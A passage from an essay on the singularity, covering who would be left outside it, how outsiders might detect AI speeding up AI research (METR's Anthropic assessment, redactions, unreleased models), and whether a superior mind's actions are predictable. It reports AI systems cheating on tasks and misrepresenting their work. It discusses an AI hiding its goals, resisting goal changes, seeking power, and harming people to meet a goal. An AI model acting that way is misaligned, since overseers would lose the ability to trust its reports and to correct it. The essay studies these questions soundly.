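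Lanier expected immortality to be cheap if software got much better. That now looks more likely than it did in 2000, given how quickly AI has improved in METR's tests. But cheap immortality also worried him. He thought the planet had no room for everyone to live almost forever, and that the same tools would make biological weapons cheap. The world could absorb a few immortals more easily, and they might even keep their efforts secret. Some people might therefore defend a high price as a safety measure, which would benefit those who could pay it.

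Even a free AI program is useless to someone without electricity or an internet connection. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. The gap in use widens sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000 a year, and in some of the least developed countries fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI. Malawi and Laos have low rates of use even after Microsoft accounts for income and internet access, probably because AI models work so poorly in their languages.

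The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that people can reach by text message, voice call or basic phone. These could give a farmer a better weather forecast or help a clinic with screening. They would raise living standards without bringing anyone much closer to post-humanity, so their users could still be outside the singularity.

Uploading would worsen the shortage of computers. A chatbot's computer can serve many customers in turn, but an upload needs a machine running for as long as that person wants to live. Outsiders would have to bid for those machines against post-humans who could earn far more with them. The price could stay too high for outsiders even as the machines became cheaper to make, just as rents can rise in a city where building costs are falling.

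### Restrictions, secrecy and law

Governments and companies can also keep a technology from people who could afford it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American AI companies don't offer their services everywhere. A model that anyone may download and run can get round some of these limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released such a model along with a free chatbot. According to MPost's *Microsoft Highlights Growing AI Divide* (2026), DeepSeek's use is highest in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. All four are under American sanctions. Restrictions on chips are harder to get round because data centres need physical hardware.

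Sandberg doubted that any group could keep a decisive technology to itself. The group would need a large enough lead to detect all its rivals and stop them from developing anything similar. It would also have to be willing to use its power, even if desperate opponents struck back irrationally. The United States could not keep nuclear weapons to itself, and Sandberg expected the same of superintelligence because there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. This is reasonable if the leaders advance at an ordinary pace. If they move from a prototype to a superintelligence in weeks, rivals only a few months behind may be too late.

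Secrecy would leave out both rich and poor. A developer could keep its best systems in-house to improve the next ones, and sell the public weaker ones. Outsiders can't copy or buy what they don't know exists, so d is zero for that part of the technology. Vinge imagined two states with secret military programs, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He feared this could cause extinction. Even if it didn't, nearly everyone in both countries would have been outside until the race was over.

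The law could exclude people more openly. A government might license enhancement as it licenses pilots, or reserve it for soldiers and officials. It might deny it to prisoners, foreigners or people with certain illnesses. A country could also ban the technology for everyone, which would leave out residents who wanted it. Moving abroad might not help them, since another country would have to admit them.

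### Isolation and absence

Some people would not know that there was a singularity to join. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven visitors away for generations. Although the islanders have refused contact, they can't have chosen to stay out of a singularity that nobody has described to them. Telling them about it would end the isolation they seem to want, and might kill many of them by introducing diseases to which they have no immunity.

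Others would miss the singularity, like the characters in one of Vinge's novels who are in stasis when it happens. People in cryonic suspension are the nearest real equivalent. Many of them would presumably have joined, since they hoped for better technology, but they can't until somebody revives them. If revival takes post-human ability, they depend on those who joined to want to revive them, and until then on ordinary people to keep their tanks full of liquid nitrogen.

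Distance would also leave people behind, by delaying what reaches them. Nelson and Phelps also describe a simpler model, in which followers adopt everything after a fixed delay of w years and so remain at e^(−gw) of the frontier. They considered it unrealistic because people adopt very profitable techniques sooner, but profit cannot shorten a radio signal's travel time. A signal from Earth reaches Mars in less than half an hour, so settlers there would be almost as well informed as people on Earth. Imported goods would take perhaps seven months to reach them and, with g at 1, would arrive at 56% of the level of the newest versions on Earth. A settlement around the nearest star, a little over four light-years away, would be at about 1.5% of Earth's level even if it could use every message immediately.

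### A divided society or a short delay

In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), Stewart Brand compared accelerating technology to a black hole, whose gravity stretches a falling traveller into a long, thin shape. He thought society could suffer "a kind of dismemberment". Some people would pass over the horizon and out of sight, while the rest still felt the pull of a technology they could no longer see. Only people near the leading edge would understand the world. Benford thought those who stayed would barely be aware of the event, but Brand thought it would affect their lives whether or not they understood it.

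Vinge expected the division to have little to do with geography. In his reply to Sandberg, he wrote that we might get something like a "third-world" spread through the whole world, "perhaps even city block by city block", with acute social strains. So far, geography matters a great deal. The share of AI users is 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and below 10% in some poor countries. Whole districts either have electricity and internet cables or lack them.

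But the figures also partly support Vinge. If 18.8% of working-age people use AI worldwide, 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, then about two-thirds of all users must live in the South. More than 70% of working-age people in the North don't use AI. The United States builds many of the leading models but ranks only 21st in AI use, at 33.0%, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*. Living near the developers evidently doesn't make someone a user. National averages can't show whether users and non-users are divided by city block, by generation or within the same office.

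The case for rapid spread is fairly strong. Microsoft calls AI the most quickly adopted technology in history, with 1.2 billion users in less than three years. People in poorer countries also seem to use AI more for learning. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that the share of use devoted to homework questions in Colombia is about 32% above the world average, and the share devoted to teaching oneself new skills is about 29% above it. If education raises d, as Nelson and Phelps thought, this learning would help these users catch up.

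Brand and Lanier could accept all of this and still worry, because the 1.2 billion use a product whose makers are already working on the next one. If everyone has last year's AI, society is equal enough as long as that AI is nearly as good as this year's. That was true of mobile phones, but it might not be true of AI during an intelligence explosion.

### Whether late entry stays possible

Being left out at first would matter less if people could join later. In the Nelson–Phelps model, if the frontier stops moving (g = 0), followers eventually close the gap for any d above zero. They also catch up in the harsher version of the model, though they could fall extremely far behind first. Ord expects growth to level off eventually, so there may be time to join.

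Latecomers could have an advantage. Vinge pointed out that, in the past, places without old infrastructure could adopt the newest kind without scrapping anything. He doubted that this would matter much in the next thirty years, partly because he expected throw-away infrastructure. People who uploaded late would also avoid the risks of the first attempts.

Humans could join later only if someone maintained a method for doing so. That method might exist just because the first people to join needed it, and they would have no use for a brain scanner afterward. If machines had joined without humans, the method might never have existed, and someone would have to develop it for our sake.

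Late entrants would also need something to live on. An outsider with a small fixed income could eventually afford entry if it mainly takes computing and computing keeps getting cheaper, but the price could rise every year if entry mainly takes land or energy that others already own. Friendly post-humans could pay for everyone with a shrinking share of their wealth as they grew richer, so waiting would do little harm except to outsiders who died in the meantime. If the post-humans were indifferent, outsiders would do better to get a place, or at least an enforceable claim to one, while they still had something to trade.

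Whether people could enter late would matter most to those born outside after the transition, because they would have no earlier chance to enter. Their parents might have refused to enter, been too poor, or lived under a government that banned entry.

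## Whether outsiders could tell that it had begun

People who want a place in the transition, or an enforceable promise from those who lead it, have to act while they still have something to bargain with, so they need to notice that it has started. Benford thought most people would barely be aware of it. Vinge allowed for something similar in a post that Finney and colleagues reproduce, where he sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a null case, in which the singularity doesn't happen "or is not recognizable".

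A singularity might be too gradual for people to recognise. Vinge told the list that when he spoke at a conference in 1982, a man in the audience thought the gentlest version had happened centuries earlier. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, argued that companies already make things no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747, so in a sense superhuman beings already exist. If so, there may be no starting date to notice. People might also overlook the research that leads to a singularity. Vinge warned that intelligence amplification could "sneak up on us" from work that didn't seem relevant.

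### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge did expect some warning, and in his replies to More and Sandberg Vinge named three symptoms to watch for.

One was a change in how people build large software. He worried that progress would stall because nobody could manage the complexity. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold improvement in computers would add the same amount of effectiveness. He would bet on the stall if programmers kept to deterministic engineering. But if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years.

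This has largely happened. Developers train the leading AI systems on examples instead of writing out their rules, and then test them to find out what they can do. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which seems closer to the misbehavior of a poorly trained animal than to an ordinary software error. Even Vinge's timing was good, since neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. But they have dominated the field ever since, including during several years of rapid but fairly steady progress. So although the symptom is good evidence that complexity has not stopped progress, it is poor evidence about when an explosion begins.

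Another symptom was that the most effective research groups would no longer be severely short of scientists, engineers and businesspeople. This is the most informative of the three because it directly tests Good's feedback loop. If machines can do research, a company can get more researchers by running more computers. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

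Changes in recruitment are also hard for outsiders to interpret. A company that stops recruiting may have automated its research or run out of money, while one that recruits heavily may be doing so because AI has made each researcher more valuable.

Vinge's last symptom was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new industries. AI developers are an early test, since they have automated so much of their own work. Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, yet the leading companies still employ thousands of researchers, who direct the systems and do what the systems can't. If other industries follow this pattern, lasting unemployment will come well after AI has transformed AI research. The building boom that Binder expects would delay it further. Recessions also put people out of work, and it takes years of data to show that the jobs aren't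 coming back. Lasting unemployment would distinguish a singularity from ordinary progress fairly well, but too late to serve as a warning.

### Why it could start inside a company

An intelligence explosion in software doesn't require new factories. Better chips take years of construction and manufacturing, but a company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately, on computers it already owns. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use these systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders could see it. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure.

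Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic has said that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025, and that share rose to over 80% in sixteen months. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically every part of the company. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas. Outsiders can't tell from these reports how much faster the research is going, because coding may not be what limits its pace.

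Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer research output from the amount of code produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa found that standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions, and outsiders can't check them without seeing the code.

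### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

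METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

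METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers: The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people had answered informal polls with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

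METR also looked for limits that might slow AI research over the next twelve months. It found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing or data, but its understanding of these limits changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in this finding.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, because that evidence could help other AI developers speed up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, added that the evidence was commercially sensitive. The worry about helping competitors is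 plausible, since publishing a method for accelerating research could accelerate everyone's. But it would justify the same cuts whether the evidence was alarming or reassuring, so outsiders can't infer from the cuts which it was.

### What the published part supports

An outsider can reasonably conclude that by October 2026 AI was considerably speeding up AI research in at least one company. METR had good access and no obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic broadly agreed with its findings. The size of the effect is much less certain, because readers can't check how METR weighed the missing evidence.

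An earlier episode suggests how much such access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

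In an intelligence explosion, the speed of progress would keep rising, and a single doubling doesn't show that it will. In one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, the speed might stay at twice the old rate or fall back. About a year of data is too little to tell a spurt from an explosion. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger.

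Full access to the evidence would not settle the question either. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had both seen the hidden evidence, and METR reports that both groups were still very unsure how to combine it. If only machines go through the singularity, an AI company's staff are outside observers too. They would know much more than the public but might still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

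### How unreleased models distort the picture

Anyone can test a released model, but the company may have a better one that it hasn't released. If the delay before release stays the same, outsiders eventually measure the correct rate of improvement, but they measure it late. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 10 points a year and the public gets each version after six months. On 1 January, the rate doubles to 20 points a year. Released models keep improving at the old rate until the end of June, because the company built them before the change. They gain 15 points over the whole year, so an outsider would estimate that progress was 1.5 times as fast as before, when it was twice as fast.

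A change in the delay can make the error worse. If the delay lengthens from six months to a year, perhaps because stronger models need more safety testing, released models gain only 5 points that year, so progress seems to have halved even though it has doubled. If the company instead starts releasing models as soon as they are ready, released models gain 25 points, and outsiders overestimate the speed of progress.

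Something like the first error seems to have occurred at Anthropic. Infobae reports that the company had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump at the Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate. Adding the internal models made that reading untenable.

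Experts also seem to have been misled. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The lower end of METR's range is compatible with Greenblatt's prediction. But if people who study AI progress were surprised, most people had little chance of detecting the acceleration from public information.

### Ranking the signs

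Outsiders can look at many things besides test scores. The table ranks six signs, starting with the hardest to hide or misread. Productivity is hard to hide, but it comes last because so many other things affect it.

| Sign | How easily it can stay hidden | How it can mislead | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and construction | Hardly at all | Rises with ordinary demand, and misses gains in software | Appears a year or more before the computers are in use |
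| Chip purchases | With difficulty | Shows how many chips a company has, not what it does with them | Appears months before use |
| Released models | A company can hold back its best | Shows only a minimum level of ability | Months behind internal models |
| Published results | Easily | Companies choose what to publish | Months late, or never appears |
| Hiring | Partly | Automation can make it rise or fall | Changes after managers trust the systems |
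| Productivity statistics | Hardly at all | Has many other causes | Probably years late |

A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the neighbours can see it. Chips are small enough to move quietly, but few companies make the best ones, and large orders show up in their sales. Construction and chip sales would give early warning of an explosion that depended on much more hardware. But steady construction doesn't show that software is improving steadily. These signs would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause.

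Released models are probably the most useful of the six for detecting an explosion in software. A company can't fake their abilities for long, because customers would notice. Epoch AI looked for acceleration with four measures of progress and found it in three, beginning around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed none. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. Tests like these can reveal acceleration but not its cause. The acceleration may have come from reasoning models, a new method that people could have invented without any help from AI.

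Published results can be more convincing than test scores when other people can check them, as with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An automated system has produced a research paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. But a company would want to keep discoveries about how to speed up AI research secret, so a lack of publications is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

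Productivity figures are slow to reflect advances in AI because companies have to release a system, other firms have to reorganise their work around it, and statisticians have to collect and revise the data. During an intelligence explosion confined to AI research, the figures might hardly change.

Revenue appears sooner but is easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined growth rises from about 4.2-fold in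 the first year to 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's own growth rate has changed.

### What companies could be made to report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report standard figures to them and to independent auditors. Some of these figures, such as a company's spending on researchers, computing for experiments and running AI systems that do research, would help to estimate whether an explosion is likely. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went into research because they lacked such figures. Others, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace at which algorithms become more efficient, would help to detect an explosion as it begins.

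They also want companies to report how they supervise their internal systems, where they rely on those systems for important research decisions, and what incidents occur. Auditors might test systems before a company uses them internally, or even work inside the company, as inspectors from the American nuclear regulator do at power stations. Such audits would help most with METR's problem, because auditors could see the hidden models without publishing the methods behind them.

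For now, outsiders' access depends mostly on AI companies' consent. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a British parliamentary committee found that the government had no legal power to access models and that independent evaluators had no guaranteed access. The committee later asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, arguing that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

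Even good reporting might not give much warning. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that signs of AI improving itself without people might appear only after the process had begun. Chan and colleagues admit that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to measure. If progress sped up tenfold, a quarterly report could arrive after advances that would previously have taken two and a half years. Governments would have to decide beforehand which readings should trigger a response, and companies would have to report those readings much more often.

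## What can be predicted about a more capable mind

Vinge thought that outsiders who knew a transition had begun still couldn't know what those who crossed would do. In Kelly's interview *Singular Visionary* (1995), he said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge later found an analogy for this, which More reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If you brought Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it. If you tried the same with a goldfish, it would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought technical progress so far had been the kind Twain could catch up with, but that the singularity would put everyone who stayed human in the goldfish's position.

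Vinge first ran into the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a website about the theory of safe AI, quotes his account of trying to write about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him nobody else could write it either. An author can make a character answer instantly but can't invent thoughts that only a cleverer person could have.

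Speed alone wouldn't create such a gap. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called a mind like ours but faster "weak superhumanity." He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

### The replies of 1998

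Hanson thought the goldfish was the wrong comparison. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and can reason about almost anything. He pointed out that even quite stupid computer programs can understand most things if somebody explains them in enough detail. People can also work together, and groups already manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict with distance, as usual, and disagreed with Vinge that there was a point beyond which nothing could be foreseen.

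This is a good answer to the goldfish analogy, but being able to express an idea doesn't mean you could have found it or can follow it in time to act on it.

Damien Sullivan made a similar argument from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper seems able to act as one. A post-human would then differ from a person as a new processor differs from an old one, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Even if a post-human found all of human knowledge obvious from birth, a broad-minded person with enough time to study its further discoveries might still understand them. Sullivan admitted that someone who was wrong about this might never find out.

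How much outsiders could understand depends heavily on how much time they have. In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, who would need more than 2,700 years to follow one day of its thought. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do might "swamp us all". Outsiders could therefore in principle be able to understand everything that post-humans did, but still never catch up.

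Insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, but in a post that Finney and colleagues include, Hal Finney asked whether the simple model of the world that guides an insect's behaviour works for the people in that world. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which sometimes saves them from people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around us. People might likewise predict post-humans in the few respects that can be described in human terms, without understanding the rest.

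But insects acquired these instincts over millions of years, through enormous numbers of deaths, while large animals went on behaving in much the same way. Butterflies have no instinct to avoid insecticide. Outsiders would face minds that kept changing, and they couldn't accept deaths on that scale as a way of learning. Finney's argument shows that we could know something about post-humans, but not that we would know enough to be safe.

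Bostrom objected that Vinge was claiming much more than present ignorance. If nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way instead of another. He thought outsiders could make predictions on two grounds:

- Competition. If many independent agents compete, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality, whatever they are like inside.
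- Values. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it wants. It would have no reason to change its most basic values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to suit them. You could then predict roughly where the world was heading by asking what the builders valued.

Bostrom suspected that there might not be many independent agents. The prediction from values assumes that the builders get what they intended, which they sometimes don't. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, so a prediction based on its builders' intentions would have been wrong. Even with the right values, the result might be hard to work out. For example, if a superintelligence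 wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, it isn't obvious what the universe would have to look like.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him. He continued to defend the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. Hanson replied on the email list that he found little to object to in this. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word.

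Vinge softened his view by allowing that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human mind. Most of what goes on in our own heads is unconscious. A superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, with a vast unconscious system doing the thinking and a conscious part not much deeper than a human's making the final decisions. Such a mind would be easier to imagine but not necessarily easier to predict, just as someone who knows a chess master well may still have no idea what move she will think of next.

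Vinge also had a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on how intelligent post-humans are. On 19 September 1998 he wrote to the list that if the parts of a distributed computer system reached or exceeded human ability, weird things would happen to the idea of a lasting self. We usually predict what people will do by asking what they want, but if minds constantly split, merge and exchange parts, no one may last long enough for that question to make sense.

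In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, Vinge compared post-human minds to companies, which grow, merge and break up while their knowledge survives. The comparison suggests a partial answer, because economists can predict some things about companies without supposing that each has a permanent self. But they mostly predict what companies will do when many of them compete, so this answer depends on competition among post-human minds, which Bostrom doubted would exist.

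Ten years later, Vinge still held the event-horizon view more strongly than most people did. But he told David Orban, in an interview published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Moravec had said something similar to him in 1982: he intended to ride the curve himself and expected to find everything quite clear. This doesn't help the people who stay behind, since by definition they don't ride the curve.

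### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict its exact moves, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict a stronger one's exact moves, at least in a game too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names this rule after Vinge. Yet you can be very confident that you will lose. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As you come to think a player is more capable, you become less sure of its actions but more sure of their result.

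You can predict how a game will end without being able to predict the moves, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal move. If it has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a machine that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

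If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the one you expected, and your position is worse than you realised. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one, so you can expect to win sooner.

You forecast the result from your belief that Deep Blue is trying to win and is better than you at finding winning moves, not from forecasts of the moves themselves. If you are wrong about what it is trying to do, your forecast can be wrong however skilled it is. A grandmaster who wants to let a child win will lose, perhaps by moves that are just as hard to foresee.

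The prediction can fail even if you know the goal. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn perfect play, so a superintelligence could only draw, and few of its moves would be surprising. At roulette its skill would be useless. Against an equal, its skill would not settle the result. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, you know that both are trying to win but not which will. This would matter to people watching a struggle between rival post-humans.

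A large enough handicap also changes the result. Deep Blue would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only its king. But outsiders could easily overestimate an advantage of this kind, such as owning all the power stations. The chess engine LeelaPieceOdds is designed to beat people even when it starts a piece or more down, and its opponents can feel throughout the game that they should be winning.

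A reader of *Vinge's Principle* objected that you could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. You could, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second you would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation. Sullivan can therefore be right that nothing Deep Blue does is beyond human comprehension, even though Vinge is right that no human will foresee it in time.

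Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows Deep Blue's goal, and nothing off the board counts toward the result. Outside chess, an observer could know a system's goal and still miss the most important effects of pursuing it. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. An outsider might well have correctly predicted that the system would cure cancer without foreseeing the tumours.

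Outsiders would usually also have to work out the mind's goal. If everything it has done so far has led to one easily described result, they might guess that it wants that result and will keep pursuing it. But the same record can fit several goals. While keys were scarce, the key-collecting program behaved much as a chest-opening program would. A more capable system might also hide its goal if it expected people to stop it.

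### Goals that are useful for almost anything

Outsiders might be able to predict some of the steps a more capable mind would take towards its final goal, even if they don't know what that goal is. If you found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, you could guess that it carried electricity efficiently from one place to another without knowing what the electricity was for.

A convergent instrumental goal is one that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro are the best-known advocates of this idea. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual examples. An agent can't fetch coffee if it no longer exists, so almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. An agent that wants as many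 paperclips as possible will want to stop people from changing its goals, because there would probably be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Resources, information and greater intelligence are also useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney suggests that most of these are forms of power.

If the argument is right, outsiders can predict some of the behaviour that matters most to them. They should expect a post-human mind to protect its electricity supply, resist interference and acquire more resources, whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer.

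Tarsney tries to make the argument precise by assuming that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards, but that we know nothing about those standards. We can then treat its goals as a random draw in which every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two doors. The first door leads to a choice among 99 of the outcomes, and the second leads to the remaining one. There is a 99% chance that the agent's favourite is behind the first door, so you can predict its choice with some confidence. But if each door leads to a different 50 outcomes, the chance is 50%, and knowing that agents like to have options doesn't help. In other cases it isn't clear which option gives more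 power. Whether a guaranteed choice among five outcomes is better than a gamble on a choice among all 100 depends on how hard the agent is to please.

Tarsney concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since its choice is then more like the one between 99 outcomes and one. The prediction would therefore be most reliable when outsiders were least able to act on it.

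Thorstad objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even without any risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that machines will permanently disempower humanity has to show both that they will seek power and that they will seek it to that extreme, whatever the consequences for everyone else.

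An agent that maximises expected value could still care about fairness if it valued fairness. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the goals of real systems resemble random draws or human values. If they are random draws, hardly any will include the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad expects advanced systems to be more like humans, because today's language models already have a good grasp of morality. When Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours and gave sensible moral reasons.

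This is some evidence that Russell's example is too crude, since the system recognized that it shouldn't take the instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do, because a dishonest job applicant can also explain why stealing is wrong, and current AI systems sometimes cheat. But Thorstad's main claim is only that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking don't prove it, and the objection seems right about that.

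Other philosophers doubt different parts of the argument. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't count power among them. Tarsney is also sceptical of arguments that training will turn any sufficiently capable system into a maximiser of expected value. Outsiders would do best to treat power-seeking as a reasonable expectation for a mind they know nothing about, and to revise it as they learn what the mind values.

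### Limits that bind any mind

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could tell that he very probably would. To predict something about post-humans, we only have to show that some futures are less likely than others. Nielsen suggested starting with futures that physics and mathematics rule out.

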